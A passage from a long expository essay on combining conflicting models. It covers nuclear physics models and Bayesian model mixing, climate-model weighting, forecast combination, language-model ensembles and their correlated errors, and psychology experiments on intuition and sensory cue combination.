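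The Unified Model also counts some motion twice. A hundred nucleons have 300 position coordinates, and the model adds five more for the shape of the drop, as if the shape could change independently of the nucleons. Frauendorf considers this double counting harmless in many applications. The models can be used together, but the result still isn't a fully consistent description of the nucleus.

### Can both models be partly true?

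Philosophers disagree about what to believe about the nucleus. In 2011 Margaret Morrison raised the worry that models of the nucleus can't all be partial truths. Partial truths about the same thing should fit together, as the structure in a CT scan and the activity in a PET scan do. But some models of the nucleus describe nucleons as colliding constantly with their neighbours, while others describe them as moving almost freely, and a nucleon can't do both.

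Perspectivists hold that a model describes its subject only from a certain point of view. They can say that the nucleus behaves like a drop when it splits and like a set of independent particles when a single nucleon changes level. Both statements can be true, just as salt can dissolve in fresh water but not in saturated water. This makes the models' successes consistent, but it sets aside what the models imply about how nucleons really move, which was Morrison's concern.

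In *Models of the Nucleus*, William Penn argues that nuclear models contradict each other about things but agree about processes. When physicists fire a particle at a nucleus and detect what comes out, some process inside the nucleus must connect the two events. Penn therefore thinks experiments give good reason to believe in the processes that the models describe. Believing in the liquid drop or the independent nucleons requires further assumptions that experiments alone can't support.

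Penn's argument explains how physicists can use both models without believing contradictory things. It helps less when both models apply to the same quantity. The drop formula gives one binding energy for lead-208, and a calculation that includes shells gives a higher one. Someone who needs that number has to choose between the models or combine them, whether or not the models agree about processes.

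### Does a deeper theory remove the conflict?

Modern physics explains much of the conflict between the drop model and the shell model. Nucleons are about 2 femtometres (2 × 10⁻¹⁵ metres) apart, roughly the range of the force between them, so they ought to disturb one another constantly. But two nucleons of the same kind can't occupy the same quantum state. Most collisions would push nucleons into occupied states, so they can't happen. As Somà reports, measurements and calculations both show that a nucleon can travel quite far through nuclear matter before it collides.

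McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, adds that the particles in the shell model are best understood as "quasiparticles", each of which is roughly a nucleon together with its effects on the nucleons around it. Quasiparticles can interact weakly even though bare nucleons interact strongly. So the shell model is approximately right about quasiparticles, and wrong only if we take it to describe bare nucleons.

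McKenzie treats the nuclear models as theories for different scales, but the ranges of nuclei they cover overlap. In his own table, the shell model applies to nuclei with 3 to 300 nucleons and the liquid-drop model to heavy nuclei with around 100. The models differ mainly in the questions they are used to answer.

A global theory would replace both models with a calculation from the forces between nucleons. Quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the quarks inside protons and neutrons, underlies these forces, but McKenzie writes that attempts to derive them from it have had limited success. Even when physicists assume a particular force, the calculation is very large. A full description of 100 nucleons involves 500 variables, and in 2018 Somà put the limit of such calculations at about 100 nucleons. In McKenzie's example, one state of samarium-154 can combine more than 10¹⁴ arrangements of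 nucleons.

Newer models can also conflict, as they do over how many neutrons a calcium nucleus can hold. Beyond a certain limit, any neutrons added to a nucleus escape. In 2019, Neufcourt, Cao and colleagues reported in *Neutron drip line in the Ca region from Bayesian model averaging* that many calculations based on the forces between nucleons put this limit near calcium-60. Models based on the density of nucleons, which are easier to apply to every nucleus, put it near calcium-70. Both groups of models agreed well with existing measurements of calcium nuclei.

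Neufcourt and colleagues averaged nine models and gave calcium-68 a 76 per cent chance of being able to hold its neutrons. They weighted each model by how well it predicted the existence of three nuclei that experimenters had already found. The calculations that put the limit near calcium-60 effectively got no weight, because nobody could yet run them for enough nuclei to include them in the average. Neufcourt and colleagues acknowledge this by describing their probabilities as conditional on the density-based approach being correct.

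### Counting the nuclei that can exist

The same group later used 11 models to estimate how many kinds of nucleus are bound, meaning that they don't immediately lose protons or neutrons (Neufcourt, Cao and colleagues, 2020, *Quantified limits of the nuclear landscape*). They first adjusted each model's predictions using its errors on measured nuclei, then combined the results by Bayesian model averaging with two sets of weights.

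For neutron-rich nuclei, the weights depended on how well each model predicted the existence of 254 nuclei that physicists had detected without measuring how firmly they hold their neutrons. For proton-rich nuclei, they depended on predictions for five nuclei that give off two protons at once. Here are five of the models:

| Model | Weight for neutron-rich nuclei | Weight for proton-rich nuclei |
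|---|---|---|
| SkM* | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| UNEDF0 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| D1M | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| FRDM-2012 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| HFB-24 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

The combined estimate was 7,708 ± 534 bound nuclei with 8 to 119 protons and at least 8 neutrons. Experimenters had observed only about 3,000. Individual models gave estimates ranging from 6,600 (HFB-24) to 8,600 (SkM*).

The weights can do little to settle this disagreement. UNEDF0 and FRDM-2012 have the same weight for neutron-rich nuclei but predict rather different totals. The models disagree most about heavy nuclei with many extra neutrons, while the weights come from nuclei that experimenters can already make. For nuclei measured after 2003, using separate weights for the two sides also produced errors similar to those from using either set alone.

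### Weights that vary with the input

Changing the weights between neutron-rich and proton-rich nuclei is a simple example of input-dependent weights. In general, if fᵢ(x) is model i's prediction for an input x, the combined prediction is

f(x) = w₁(x)f₁(x) + w₂(x)f₂(x) + … + wₙ(x)fₙ(x),

where the weights for each input add up to 1. For a nucleus, x is its number of protons and neutrons. The weights don't depend on the outcome being forecast, so this avoids the problem with the snow and rain specialists.

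The main difficulty is a lack of data. If every nucleus had its own independent weights, a single measurement would have to determine all the weights for that nucleus. Bayesian hierarchical stacking, an extension of stacking that Yao, Vehtari and others published in 2022, deals with this by sharing information between nuclei. Suppose three measurements in one region favour a model so strongly that ordinary stacking would give it a weight of 1 there, but its weight across the whole chart is 0.4. The hierarchical method gives it a weight between 0.4 and 1 in that region. More measurements there would let the weight move further from 0.4.

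*Local Bayesian Dirichlet mixing of imperfect models* (Kejzlar, Neufcourt and Nazarewicz, 2023) applies a method of this kind to nuclei. The method assigns each model a positive number αᵢ(x) for each nucleus x, and the model's average weight is its αᵢ(x) divided by the total for all the models. Two models with values of 30 and 10 have average weights of 0.75 and 0.25. Values of 0.3 and 0.1 give the same averages but express the belief that one model probably deserves nearly all the weight and we aren't sure which. In one version, the logarithm of αᵢ(x) changes linearly with the numbers of protons and neutrons. In a more flexible version, it can follow any smooth pattern across the chart of nuclei.

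They combined nine models to predict the energy needed to remove two neutrons from a nucleus. They fitted the weights to 521 nuclei from a 2003 data set and tested the predictions on 59 nuclei from later measurements. For Bayesian model averaging they used only eight nuclei to set the weights, because a large data set would have put all the weight on one model. The errors below are root-mean-square errors in MeV, so large misses count heavily:

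| Method | Error on fitted nuclei | Error on test nuclei |
|---|---|---|
| Worst single model (SkM*) | 1.19 | 1.14 |
| Best single model (HFB-24) | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Bayesian model averaging | 0.38–0.40 | 0.32 |
| Same weights everywhere | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Varying weights, straight-line version | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Varying weights, flexible version | 0.25 | 0.33 |

Every combination predicted the test nuclei better than the best single model. Varying the weights improved the fit to the 521 nuclei but not the predictions for new ones, which suggests that some of the improvement came from fitting chance patterns in the data. Kejzlar and colleagues write that varying weights also beat Bayesian model averaging on the test nuclei, but their figures show slightly larger errors for varying weights. With only 59 test nuclei, a difference of 0.01 or 0.02 MeV means little. The paper is unclear about whether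 those 59 included the eight nuclei used for Bayesian model averaging. If they did, that method had a small advantage.

Methods with varying weights estimated uncertainty better. If a method gives ranges that should contain the true value 90 per cent of the time, about 90 per cent of the measured values should fall inside them. The methods with varying weights came closest to this standard across the ranges that Kejzlar and colleagues checked. This helps physicists judge how far to trust predictions for nuclei that nobody has measured.

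Kejzlar and colleagues also tried correcting each model's errors before mixing the models. This improved most of the individual models, but when the mixture used the same weights for every nucleus, its test error rose from 0.31 MeV to between 0.41 and 0.46 MeV. After correction, every model matched the fitted nuclei almost perfectly, so how well a model fit those nuclei was no longer a guide to how much weight to give it.

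## Measured results of ensembles in climate science, forecasting and machine learning

The nuclear physicists' mixtures predicted new measurements better than any single model in them. Climate scientists, economists and AI developers also use ensembles, which combine the outputs of several models into one prediction. Some ensembles predict better than their best member and others predict worse, depending on how accurate the members are and whether they make the same mistakes.

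### The error of an average

Suppose one forecast is 10, another is 20, and the true value is 14. The average forecast is 15, so its squared error is 1. The squared errors of the two forecasts are 16 and 36, which average 26. Each forecast is 5 away from 15, so their spread (the average squared distance from the average forecast) is 25. The squared error of the average forecast equals the average squared error of the two forecasts minus their spread, or 1 = 26 − 25.

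This is true of any weighted average. Write fᵢ for the forecasts, wᵢ for their weights, f for the combined forecast and y for the truth. Then

(f − y)² = Σ wᵢ(fᵢ − y)² − Σ wᵢ(fᵢ − f)².

*Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) gives a short proof of the identity. Each error fᵢ − y equals (fᵢ − f) + (f − y), where f is the combined forecast, a weighted average of the fᵢ. Squaring both sides and taking the weighted average leaves the spread plus the squared error of the combined forecast. The cross terms vanish because the weighted deviations from the average sum to zero. *Bias-Variance Decompositions for Margin Losses* (2022) credits the equal-weight version to Krogh and Vedelsby, and *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) extends the identity to other measures of error.

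The spread can't be negative, so the squared error of the average is never larger than the members' average squared error. But it can be larger than the best member's. If the truth in the example were 30, the members' average squared error would be 250, the spread would still be 25, and the combined forecast's squared error would be 225. The forecast of 20 alone would have a squared error of 100. Averaging worked when the truth was 14 because the two forecasts erred in opposite directions, but it doesn't remove the error they share when both are too low.

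Adding a bad model can increase the spread and still make the combined forecast less accurate. If the true value is 14 and a third model forecasts 60, the spread rises to about 467, but the average squared error rises to about 723. The combined forecast is now 30, and its squared error is 256.

Correlation measures how far errors are shared. Suppose n unbiased forecasts have errors of the same typical size, and every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ. Their average is then as accurate as the average of

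n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasts. If ρ is 0.2, ten forecasts count as 3.6 independent ones, and even a million count as fewer than 5.

### Weighting climate models

Research centres around the world run their climate models on the same scenarios as part of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP). The simplest way to summarise the results is to weight every model equally, which climate scientists call "model democracy". But some models reproduce the past climate better than others, and many share code.

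*Climate Model Code Genealogy* (Kuma, 2023) traces how climate models descend from one another. According to Eos, an earth science magazine, the genealogy covers 167 models and sorts them into 12 families by the code for their atmospheric physics. Models in the same family tend to give similar estimates of climate sensitivity, which is how much the Earth warms in response to carbon dioxide. Agreement among twenty models adapted from the same code is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among twenty models written separately.

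Brunner, Pendergrass and colleagues (2020), in *Reduced global warming from CMIP6 projections when weighting models by performance*, correct for both problems with a method that builds on work by Reto Knutti and others. Model i has a distance Dᵢ from past observations and a distance Sᵢⱼ from each other model j. Its weight is proportional to

exp(−(Dᵢ/σ_D)²) ÷ (1 + Σⱼ exp(−(Sᵢⱼ/σ_S)²)),

where the sum runs over the other models. The top line rewards accuracy. A model that matches the observations perfectly scores 1, one at a distance of σ_D scores 0.37, and one at twice that distance scores 0.02. The bottom line penalises similarity. If a model has an exact copy and resembles nothing else, the bottom line is 2, so the model and its copy get half a vote each.

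Suppose two identical models project 5°C of warming, an unrelated model projects 3°C, and all three match the past equally well. Model democracy weights them equally, which gives an average of 4.3°C. The formula gives each of the identical models a quarter of the weight and the unrelated model half, which gives an average of 4°C.

The measure of accuracy combines five comparisons with the climate of 1980 to 2014, covering the patterns and variability of temperature and air pressure, and the warming trend. The trend is the most closely related to future warming, but it's also the noisiest. Runs of the same model with different starting conditions can differ in their trends as much as different models do. Using several comparisons makes a model less likely to get a large weight by luck.

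Brunner and colleagues applied the method to 33 models to project warming between 1995–2014 and 2081–2100. Under a very high emissions scenario, the weights lowered the projection from 4.1°C to 3.7°C (likely range 3.1 to 4.6°C). Some of the models that project the most warming received less weight because they had matched the past poorly. Under a low emissions scenario, the projection fell by only 0.1°C, to 1°C.

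Nobody can yet check these projections against the climate at the end of the century, so Brunner and colleagues treated one older model at a time as if it were the real world. They weighted the newer models by how well they matched the older model's simulated past, then compared the weighted projection with its simulated future. Weighting improved the projections by about 17 per cent on average. This is good evidence that the method can find the models that best resemble a given climate, but the test can't detect an error that all the models share, because the model standing in for the real world has the same error.

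Climate scientists still disagree about how far to weight some models over others. In its sixth assessment, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change moved away from treating all models equally ("model democracy") by discounting "hot" models, which had simulated too much warming in the past. In *To What Extent Does Discounting ‘Hot’ Climate Models Improve the Predictive Skill*, McDonnell, Bauer and Proistosescu found that this reduced errors in projected temperature across most regions. They warn, however, that weighting by temperature alone can make other projections unreliable.

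*Estimating Climate Sensitivity Using Bayesian Model Averaging for CMIP Models* (2026) weights CMIP models by how well they forecast observations held out from fitting. *ClimateBench v2.0* (2026) reports that weighting models by performance and independence has shown promise for particular uses. It finds no consensus on how observations of today's climate should limit projections more generally, and calls rainfall and extreme weather especially difficult.

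Even the direction of the correction for temperature is in dispute. Aris (2026), in *The world is on track to warm 25% more*, reports on a new way of grading models in which the discounted hot models were the accurate ones. On that grading, existing policies lead to 3.25°C of warming instead of 2.6°C. A press account of one analysis doesn't overturn the earlier weights, but it shows how much projected warming can depend on how models are graded.

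### Equal and fitted weights in forecasting

Economists have combined forecasts since at least 1969, when John Bates and Clive Granger published a paper later reprinted as *The Combination of Forecasts* (2010). They combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers, using each set's past errors to choose its weight. The combined forecasts could have a lower average squared error than either original set.

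If two unbiased forecasts have error variances (average squared errors) of v₁ and v₂, and the covariance of their errors is c, the best weight for the first is

w₁ = (v₂ − c) ÷ (v₁ + v₂ − 2c).

The second forecast gets the rest of the weight. The lecture notes *Combination of Forecasts* state a theorem that a combination with these weights never does worse than the better of the two forecasts. Clemen and Winkler (1986) give the version for any number of forecasts.

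In practice, equal weights are often as good as fitted ones. *Combining forecasts* (Clemen, 1989) reviewed more than 200 publications on the subject. The textbook chapter *Forecast combinations* quotes Clemen's conclusion that combining forecasts almost always improves accuracy, and adds that a simple average "has proven hard to beat".

Part of the explanation is that the best weights have to be estimated from limited data. Suppose the error variances are 4 and 9:

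| Correlation of the errors | Best weight on the first forecast | Error variance with the best weights | Error variance with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 2.77 | 3.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 3.86 | 4.75 |
| 0.8 | 1.24 | 3.81 | 5.65 |

In the last row, the second forecast gets a negative weight. It is less accurate than the first and shares most of its error, so subtracting some of it cancels part of that error. This works if the correlation is 0.8, but someone with a short record could easily confuse 0.5 with 0.8 and choose a very different weight. With ten forecasts, there are 55 variances and covariances to estimate.

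The possible gain from fitting weights is also small when the forecasts are about equally good. If two forecasts have independent errors with variances of 4 and 5, the best weights give a combined error variance of 2.22, and equal weights give 2.25. A small mistake in the fitted weights can cancel this advantage.

Fitted weights, like Hedge's, can favour a model that is no longer the best. *Pooling of Forecasts* (2002) considers sudden shifts, such as a lasting jump in the level of the quantity being forecast. Equal weights keep every model in the average, including one that becomes the best only after the shift.

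Fitted weights sometimes outperform equal weights. Winkler and Makridakis (1983) tested five ways of estimating weights in *The Combination of Forecasts*, and two gave more accurate forecasts overall than the simple average. Equal weights are a sensible choice when the members have similar records and there is little data, but not when one member is clearly worse. In the table, equal weights do better than the first forecast alone only when the errors are uncorrelated.

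### Deep ensembles and mixtures of experts

Machine learning researchers can build an ensemble by training several copies of a neural network from different random starting points and averaging their predicted probabilities. Balaji Lakshminarayanan and colleagues popularised this method, called a deep ensemble, in 2017. The copies differ most on unfamiliar inputs, so their disagreement is a useful warning that a prediction may be wrong. But the copies usually share a design and training data, so if the data contain a misleading pattern, every copy may learn it.

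In a mixture of experts, as in some of the mixtures of nuclear models, the weights depend on the input. In the original version, from 1991, several small networks (the experts) each make a prediction, and a "gating" network assigns the weights. Training adjusts all the networks together. An expert that does slightly better on some inputs gets more weight on them, so it learns more from them and becomes more specialised.

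Many current language models contain layers of "experts", each of which is a small part of one layer rather than a separate theory of the world. For every word or piece of a word, a router selects a few experts, and their combined output goes to the next layer. An expert can't answer a question alone, and training rewards only the output of the whole network. "Mixtral of Experts" (2024), which describes a model with eight experts in each layer, looked for specialisation in subjects such as biology or philosophy and found no obvious pattern. A reasoner with conflicting models is more like a system that combines the answers of several complete language models.

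### How often language models share errors

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. In a set of 71 models, the wrong answers matched 60 per cent of the time, whereas random choices among the three wrong answers would match a third of the time. In another set of 349 models, the figure was 42 per cent, against 13 per cent by chance. The more accurate two models were, the more often their wrong answers matched, even when they came from different companies.

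Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied language models as judges that pick the better of two responses. They measured how many independent judges each group was worth, using the formula for correlated errors given earlier. These are their results for 400 pairs of responses:

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
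|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

Adding the five small models to the six large ones made the vote more accurate because the small models, although far less accurate, made different mistakes. A vote of just the three most accurate models still did best, so the small models' different mistakes didn't fully make up for their lower accuracy. On another 300 pairs, where the large models had little advantage, a vote of all eleven did best.

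Mistakes in the answer key could explain some of the shared errors, because good judges would agree on a correct answer that the key marks wrong. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly changing up to 10 per cent of the key barely altered the correlation for their main group of small models. This result is less reassuring for the large models, which make so few mistakes that a few errors in the key could account for many of those mistakes.

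*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for human forecasters. The comparison may exaggerate the difference if the humans answered different questions, since some events are unpredictable for everyone. For example, if two ideal forecasters both give rain a 70 per cent chance and it stays dry, they make the same error without sharing any misconception.

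Choosing models from different companies reduces shared errors less than we might expect. *Hidden Clones* (2026) found that the errors of models that interpret images had a correlation of 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families. But its 17 models from eight families were worth fewer than three independent voters. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a checker from a different family shared no fewer errors with the original judge. The only reliable way to find out whether two models make different mistakes is to compare their responses to questions with known answers.

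### Mixing models or asking one model again

*Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) reported that a system made only of open-source models beat GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well models follow instructions. Several models wrote responses, and another model combined them. A user could instead get the same number of responses from the best single model.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, repeated the test with the same six models. The mixture won 59.1 per cent of its comparisons with a reference model. When they replaced the six models' responses with six from the best model, it won 65.7 per cent. Alone, the best model won 53.1 per cent and the worst 25.4 per cent, so mixing models had added variety but greatly lowered the quality of the responses being combined. Across more than 200 further experiments, both variety and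 quality helped, but quality mattered more.

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) compared combinations of models of similar accuracy with repeated samples from a single model. Three different models beat three samples from the best one by an average of 2.7 percentage points. The errors of different models had a correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.80 for repeated samples. The advantage ranged from 1 to 5 points depending on how Chen divided the samples. On a set of mathematics problems, it was 2 points, which could have been chance.

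*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured similar correlations for rough numerical estimates. On one data set, the errors of two estimates had a correlation of 0.91 if they came from the same model and 0.59 if they came from different models. By the formula for correlated errors, any number of estimates from one model would be worth at most 1.1 independent estimates, and any number from different models at most 1.7.

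A majority vote over repeated samples can make answers worse. If a model answers a yes/no question correctly 40 per cent of the time, a majority vote over 15 samples will be right only 21 per cent of the time. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested small models from two families on 198 hard science questions. Voting backfired on 57 per cent of the questions for one family and 66 per cent for the other.

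Mixing models also has some support from forecasting. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) compared teams of five forecasts on 113 questions about real events. They used a score that gives 0 for always forecasting 50 per cent and 100 for perfect foresight. The best team took two forecasts from a model fine-tuned for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 ranked third by itself, but removing it lowered the team's score the most, by 1.7 points, because its forecasts were less like the others'. Removing GPT-5 or Gemini lowered the score by less than 0.1.

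These differences are small, and Aitchison and colleagues chose the best team using the same questions they scored it on. They also allowed at most three forecasts from any model, so they never compared the mixed team with five forecasts from one model.

### Voting against the best member

An ensemble is useful only if it beats what the user would have done otherwise, which is often to use the best model alone. Donghwan Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, formed every group of three from 30 language models. A majority vote beat the group's best member in only 10 per cent of them. This is a demanding test because it uses the same questions to choose the best member and to score the results. When Kim chose the best member on half the questions and scored on the other half, the vote beat that member in 19 per cent of groups.

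In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent, but some of those correct answers were probably guesses, so a better way of combining the answers might not score that high. Chen gave a group of models 79 science questions with and without multiple-choice options. With the options, at least one model got each question right, but without them there were ten questions that no model got right.

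A method that picks one of the models' answers must fail when they are all wrong. On one set of mathematics problems, Chen's best model was right 83.6 per cent of the time, and all 67 models failed together on 5.2 per cent. Perfect selection would therefore score 94.8 per cent, 11.2 points more than the best model. A standard statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted that they would all fail on only about 2 per cent of the problems.

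Correlations between pairs can't determine how often a whole group fails. Suppose three models answer four yes/no questions, and each gets two wrong:

| Question | Wrong models in group A | Wrong models in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | first, second and third | first and second |
| 2 | first | first and third |
| 3 | second | second and third |
| 4 | third | none |

In both groups, every pair of models shares exactly one mistake, and the correlation between their errors is zero. But a majority vote gets three questions right in group A and only one in group B. Perfect selection would get three right in group A and all four in group B. As with the three councillors' votes, comparing the models in pairs misses something that affects the whole group's results.

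### What the combined answer leaves out

Most ensembles combine only their members' outputs. If two models forecast 10 and 20, the average is 15 whether the difference comes from the data, the treatment of a physical process, or the interpretation of the question. Some ensembles also report the spread, which shows how much the forecasts differ but not why.

A scientist who knew why a model ran hot could work out which of its other projections the fault would affect. This matters when someone uses the same ensemble for a new question, because McDonnell and colleagues found that weights based on past temperature may not suit other climate variables. For example, a fault in how a model represents clouds might also affect its rainfall, while a wrong estimate of past air pollution might affect only its simulation of the past. Giving both models a low weight does not distinguish between these faults.

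A reasoner who keeps the models separate can investigate such differences, but this helps only if the question contains some clue about which model to trust. Chen tested four programs that tried to pick the best of 15 language models for each question. One achieved 9 per cent of the possible improvement over always using the model that was best overall, a gain that could have been chance. Another picked that model every time, and the other two did worse than if they had done the same. Chen concludes that the wording of a question carries little information about which model will be right when the strongest ones disagree.

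Systems that combine written responses have more information to use, because the model that writes the final answer receives the other models' reasoning. It could detect that two responses rely on different assumptions and check which one fits the question. But the tests by Li and colleagues score only the final response, so they don't show whether the combining model does this or just copies the response that looks best.

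## Experiments on people who hold conflicting models

People can hold conflicting models in their heads as well as on paper. A child who watches the sky learns that the Sun moves, then later learns at school that the Earth goes round the Sun. If beliefs can be fragmented, the child may keep both models. Most experiments test either whether people keep both models or whether they benefit from doing so, but not both.

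### Learned science and earlier intuitions

Shtulman and Valcarcel (2011), in *Ghosts of Theories Past*, asked 65 American college students to judge 200 statements true or false as quickly as they could without losing accuracy. For half the statements, intuition and science give the same answer, as with "The moon revolves around the Earth". For the other half they conflict, as with "The Earth revolves around the sun". Each subject had equal numbers of true and false statements, and the two halves used the same sentence patterns. These are some of the results:

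| Subject | Correct, no conflict | Correct, conflict | Extra time with conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 90% | 74% | 0.60 s |
| Physiology | 94% | 71% | 0.52 s |
| Matter | 90% | 61% | 0.40 s |
| Astronomy | 83% | 66% | 0.24 s |
| Evolution | 72% | 47% | 0.17 s |
| Mechanics | 78% | 50% | 0.15 s |
| Average of all ten subjects | 84% | 63% | 0.34 s |

The paper's text gives the average delay as 0.44 seconds, which doesn't match its table. The text also reports a longer delay in subjects that people usually learn later, such as evolution, while the table shows a shorter one.

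The mistakes alone don't show that the students held two theories. The students got only half of the conflicting mechanics statements right, as they would have by guessing, so many may never have learned the scientific theory. The delay on correct answers is better evidence, because most students who answered correctly had presumably learned the science and still hesitated. This delay was statistically significant in nine of the ten subject areas. But some conflicting statements may have been harder for other reasons. "Coral is alive" is less familiar than "Fish are alive", and the test counts "Fire is composed of matter" as false, although a flame contains hot gas.

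Bonar reports in *science fact or fiction* that Shtulman and Valcarcel published a larger version in 2012 with 150 students. It covered five concepts in each of the ten subjects, and the conflict appeared in 86 per cent of the concepts.

Experience seems to reduce the mistakes more than the delay. *Tensions Between Science and Intuition Across the Lifespan* (Shtulman and Harrington, 2016) gave the test to 104 younger adults and 48 older ones. The delay was 0.36 seconds for the younger group and 0.69 for the older, though older people also took longer over every kind of statement. The older group included ten science professors, whose accuracy fell by only 9 percentage points on conflicting statements, compared with 20 for the others. The professors' delay was 0.46 seconds, compared with 0.72 for the others. The difference in delay wasn't statistically significant, but a group of ten is too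 small to rule out a real one.

The professors answered questions outside their own fields, which may explain some of their hesitation. *An fMRI study of scientists with a Ph.D. in physics* (Allaire-Duquette, Brault Foisy and colleagues, 2021) tested 25 physicists on physics. They got 96 per cent of the ordinary statements right and 81 per cent of the conflicting ones, which took them 0.64 seconds longer. Brain scans showed that the conflicting statements also produced more activity in frontal regions that help people suppress a tempting response. This fits the idea that the physicists were suppressing an intuitive answer, but the same regions are active in many demanding tasks, and some comparisons did not correct for the large number of brain locations tested.

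Teaching can help people choose the scientific answer without removing its conflict with intuition. In *Tempering the tension between science and intuition* (Shtulman and Young, 2024), 138 students took a seven-minute tutorial on either life or matter. In the subject they had studied, their accuracy on statements where science and intuition conflict rose from 81 to 92 per cent. They also answered faster afterwards, but their speed improved just as much in the subject they hadn't studied, so the gain in speed probably came from practice with the test.

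Other studies find lower accuracy more consistently than slower responses. In *Inhibitory control and counterintuitive science and maths reasoning in adolescence* (2018), adolescents got 82 per cent of control questions right but only 55 per cent of questions that invited a misconception, which also took them about 1.5 seconds longer to answer. *Neural Mechanisms of Inhibition in Scientific Reasoning* (2024) also found lower accuracy where science and intuition conflict, but a significant delay for only one of the two types of conflicting statement.

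It is less clear that the older intuitions form a theory. They might be largely unconnected beliefs, such as "coats produce heat". Shtulman and Harrington favour a theory because the delay appears for at least four of the five concepts in every subject and even scientists show it. But several unrelated mistakes could each cause a delay, so this is weak evidence that people reason from one connected model.

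None of these experiments tests whether keeping the older model is useful. Shtulman and Harrington suggest that everyday experience and phrases like "warm coat" help preserve it. Like the flat map, the idea that coats produce heat works within a limited scope. Someone who relies on it will dress sensibly for winter but wrongly expect a coat to make a snowman melt faster.

### Combining sight and touch

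The senses also give conflicting information, and experimenters can control the size of the conflict. Ernst and Banks (2002) asked people to judge the height of a raised ridge by sight, by touch, or by both. If the two senses give unbiased estimates with independent errors, the most precise way to combine them is to weight each estimate by the inverse of its variance, as in Karnofsky's formula for the value of an action.

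Suppose vision gives a height of 58 mm with a variance of 1, and touch gives 52 mm with a variance of 4. Vision then gets four times as much weight as touch (0.8 against 0.2), so the combined estimate is 56.8 mm. Its variance is 0.8, lower than that of either sense alone.

Ernst and Banks first measured how precisely people could judge the height with each sense separately. Then they used mirrors and devices that pushed back against the fingers to make the ridge look up to 6 mm taller or shorter than it felt. They also added visual noise that varied randomly from trial to trial. People could reliably detect a height difference of about 8.5 per cent by touch alone. By sight alone, they could detect 4 per cent without noise and 20 per cent with the most noise. The formula predicts from these figures that the visual weight should be about 0.82 without noise and 0.15 with the most noise.

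People's judgements came close to the predictions. Their combined estimates were about as precise as the formula predicts, which shows that combining the senses improved their precision. But the two senses never differed by more than 11 per cent, and Ernst and Banks noted that people might ignore one of them if the conflict were larger.

### Deciding whether two cues have the same cause

Averaging two cues makes sense only if both are about the same thing. When a ventriloquist's puppet moves its mouth, the audience hears the voice coming from the puppet, but nobody merges a voice from behind them with a face in front. In *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception* (2007), Körding, Beierholm and colleagues proposed that people estimate the probability that the cues have a common cause and use it to decide how far to combine them.

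In their model, the estimated position of a sound is

p × (position if the sound and light share a source) + (1 − p) × (position if they don't),

where p is the probability of a shared source, given what the person saw and heard. Bayes' rule determines p. A large gap between the cues lowers it, because a single source would then require an unusually large error in sight or hearing. The model also allows for people's expectation that things are more often in front of them than to the side.

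Suppose someone hears a sound straight ahead and sees a flash 10 degrees to the right. With the average values that Körding and colleagues fitted to their participants, the probability that the two share a source is about 27 per cent. The best estimate of the sound's location would be 9.2 degrees to the right if they share a source, because vision is much more precise than hearing, and straight ahead if they don't. Weighting these estimates by their probabilities gives a combined estimate of about 2.5 degrees to the right. If the sound instead seems to come from 10 degrees to the right and the flash from 10 degrees to the left, the probability of a shared source falls to 8 per cent and the flash has much less influence.

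Nineteen people reported the positions of flashes and sounds at five locations. With four fitted values, the model explained 97 per cent of the variation in the average responses. It predicted individual responses better than models that always combined the cues or always kept them apart. It also outperformed the earlier models Körding and colleagues tested, which allowed partial combination without estimating the cause.

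On each trial, the model gives some weight both to the possibility that the cues belong together and to the possibility that they don't. People don't simply choose one possibility and then average the cues or keep them separate. *Coupling Causal Inference and Cross-Modal Recalibration* (2026), a review of later work, also describes a gradual change from combining cues to separating them.

In another experiment, people reported whether the light and sound had the same source. When they answered no, they tended to point to a position farther from the light than the sound actually was. In the model, this apparent repulsion is a selection effect. People are more likely to report separate sources when a hearing error places the sound far from the light, so the trials where they answered no contain more errors in that direction.

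This approach addresses Cotton-Barratt's worry about averaging two estimates that disagree far more than their uncertainties allow. Such a disagreement is evidence about whether to average them. A person whose sight and hearing disagree this much can conclude that the cues come from two sources and are both right. That explanation isn't available for two theories of the same nucleus, so one of them must be wrong about something.

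### Which learning system controls a choice

Some researchers think the brain also chooses between different systems for learning what to do. In a 2005 paper, Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan described two. A "model-based" system predicts an action's consequences from what it has learned about the situation. A "model-free" system stores a value for each action, based on past rewards, without representing why the action was rewarded.

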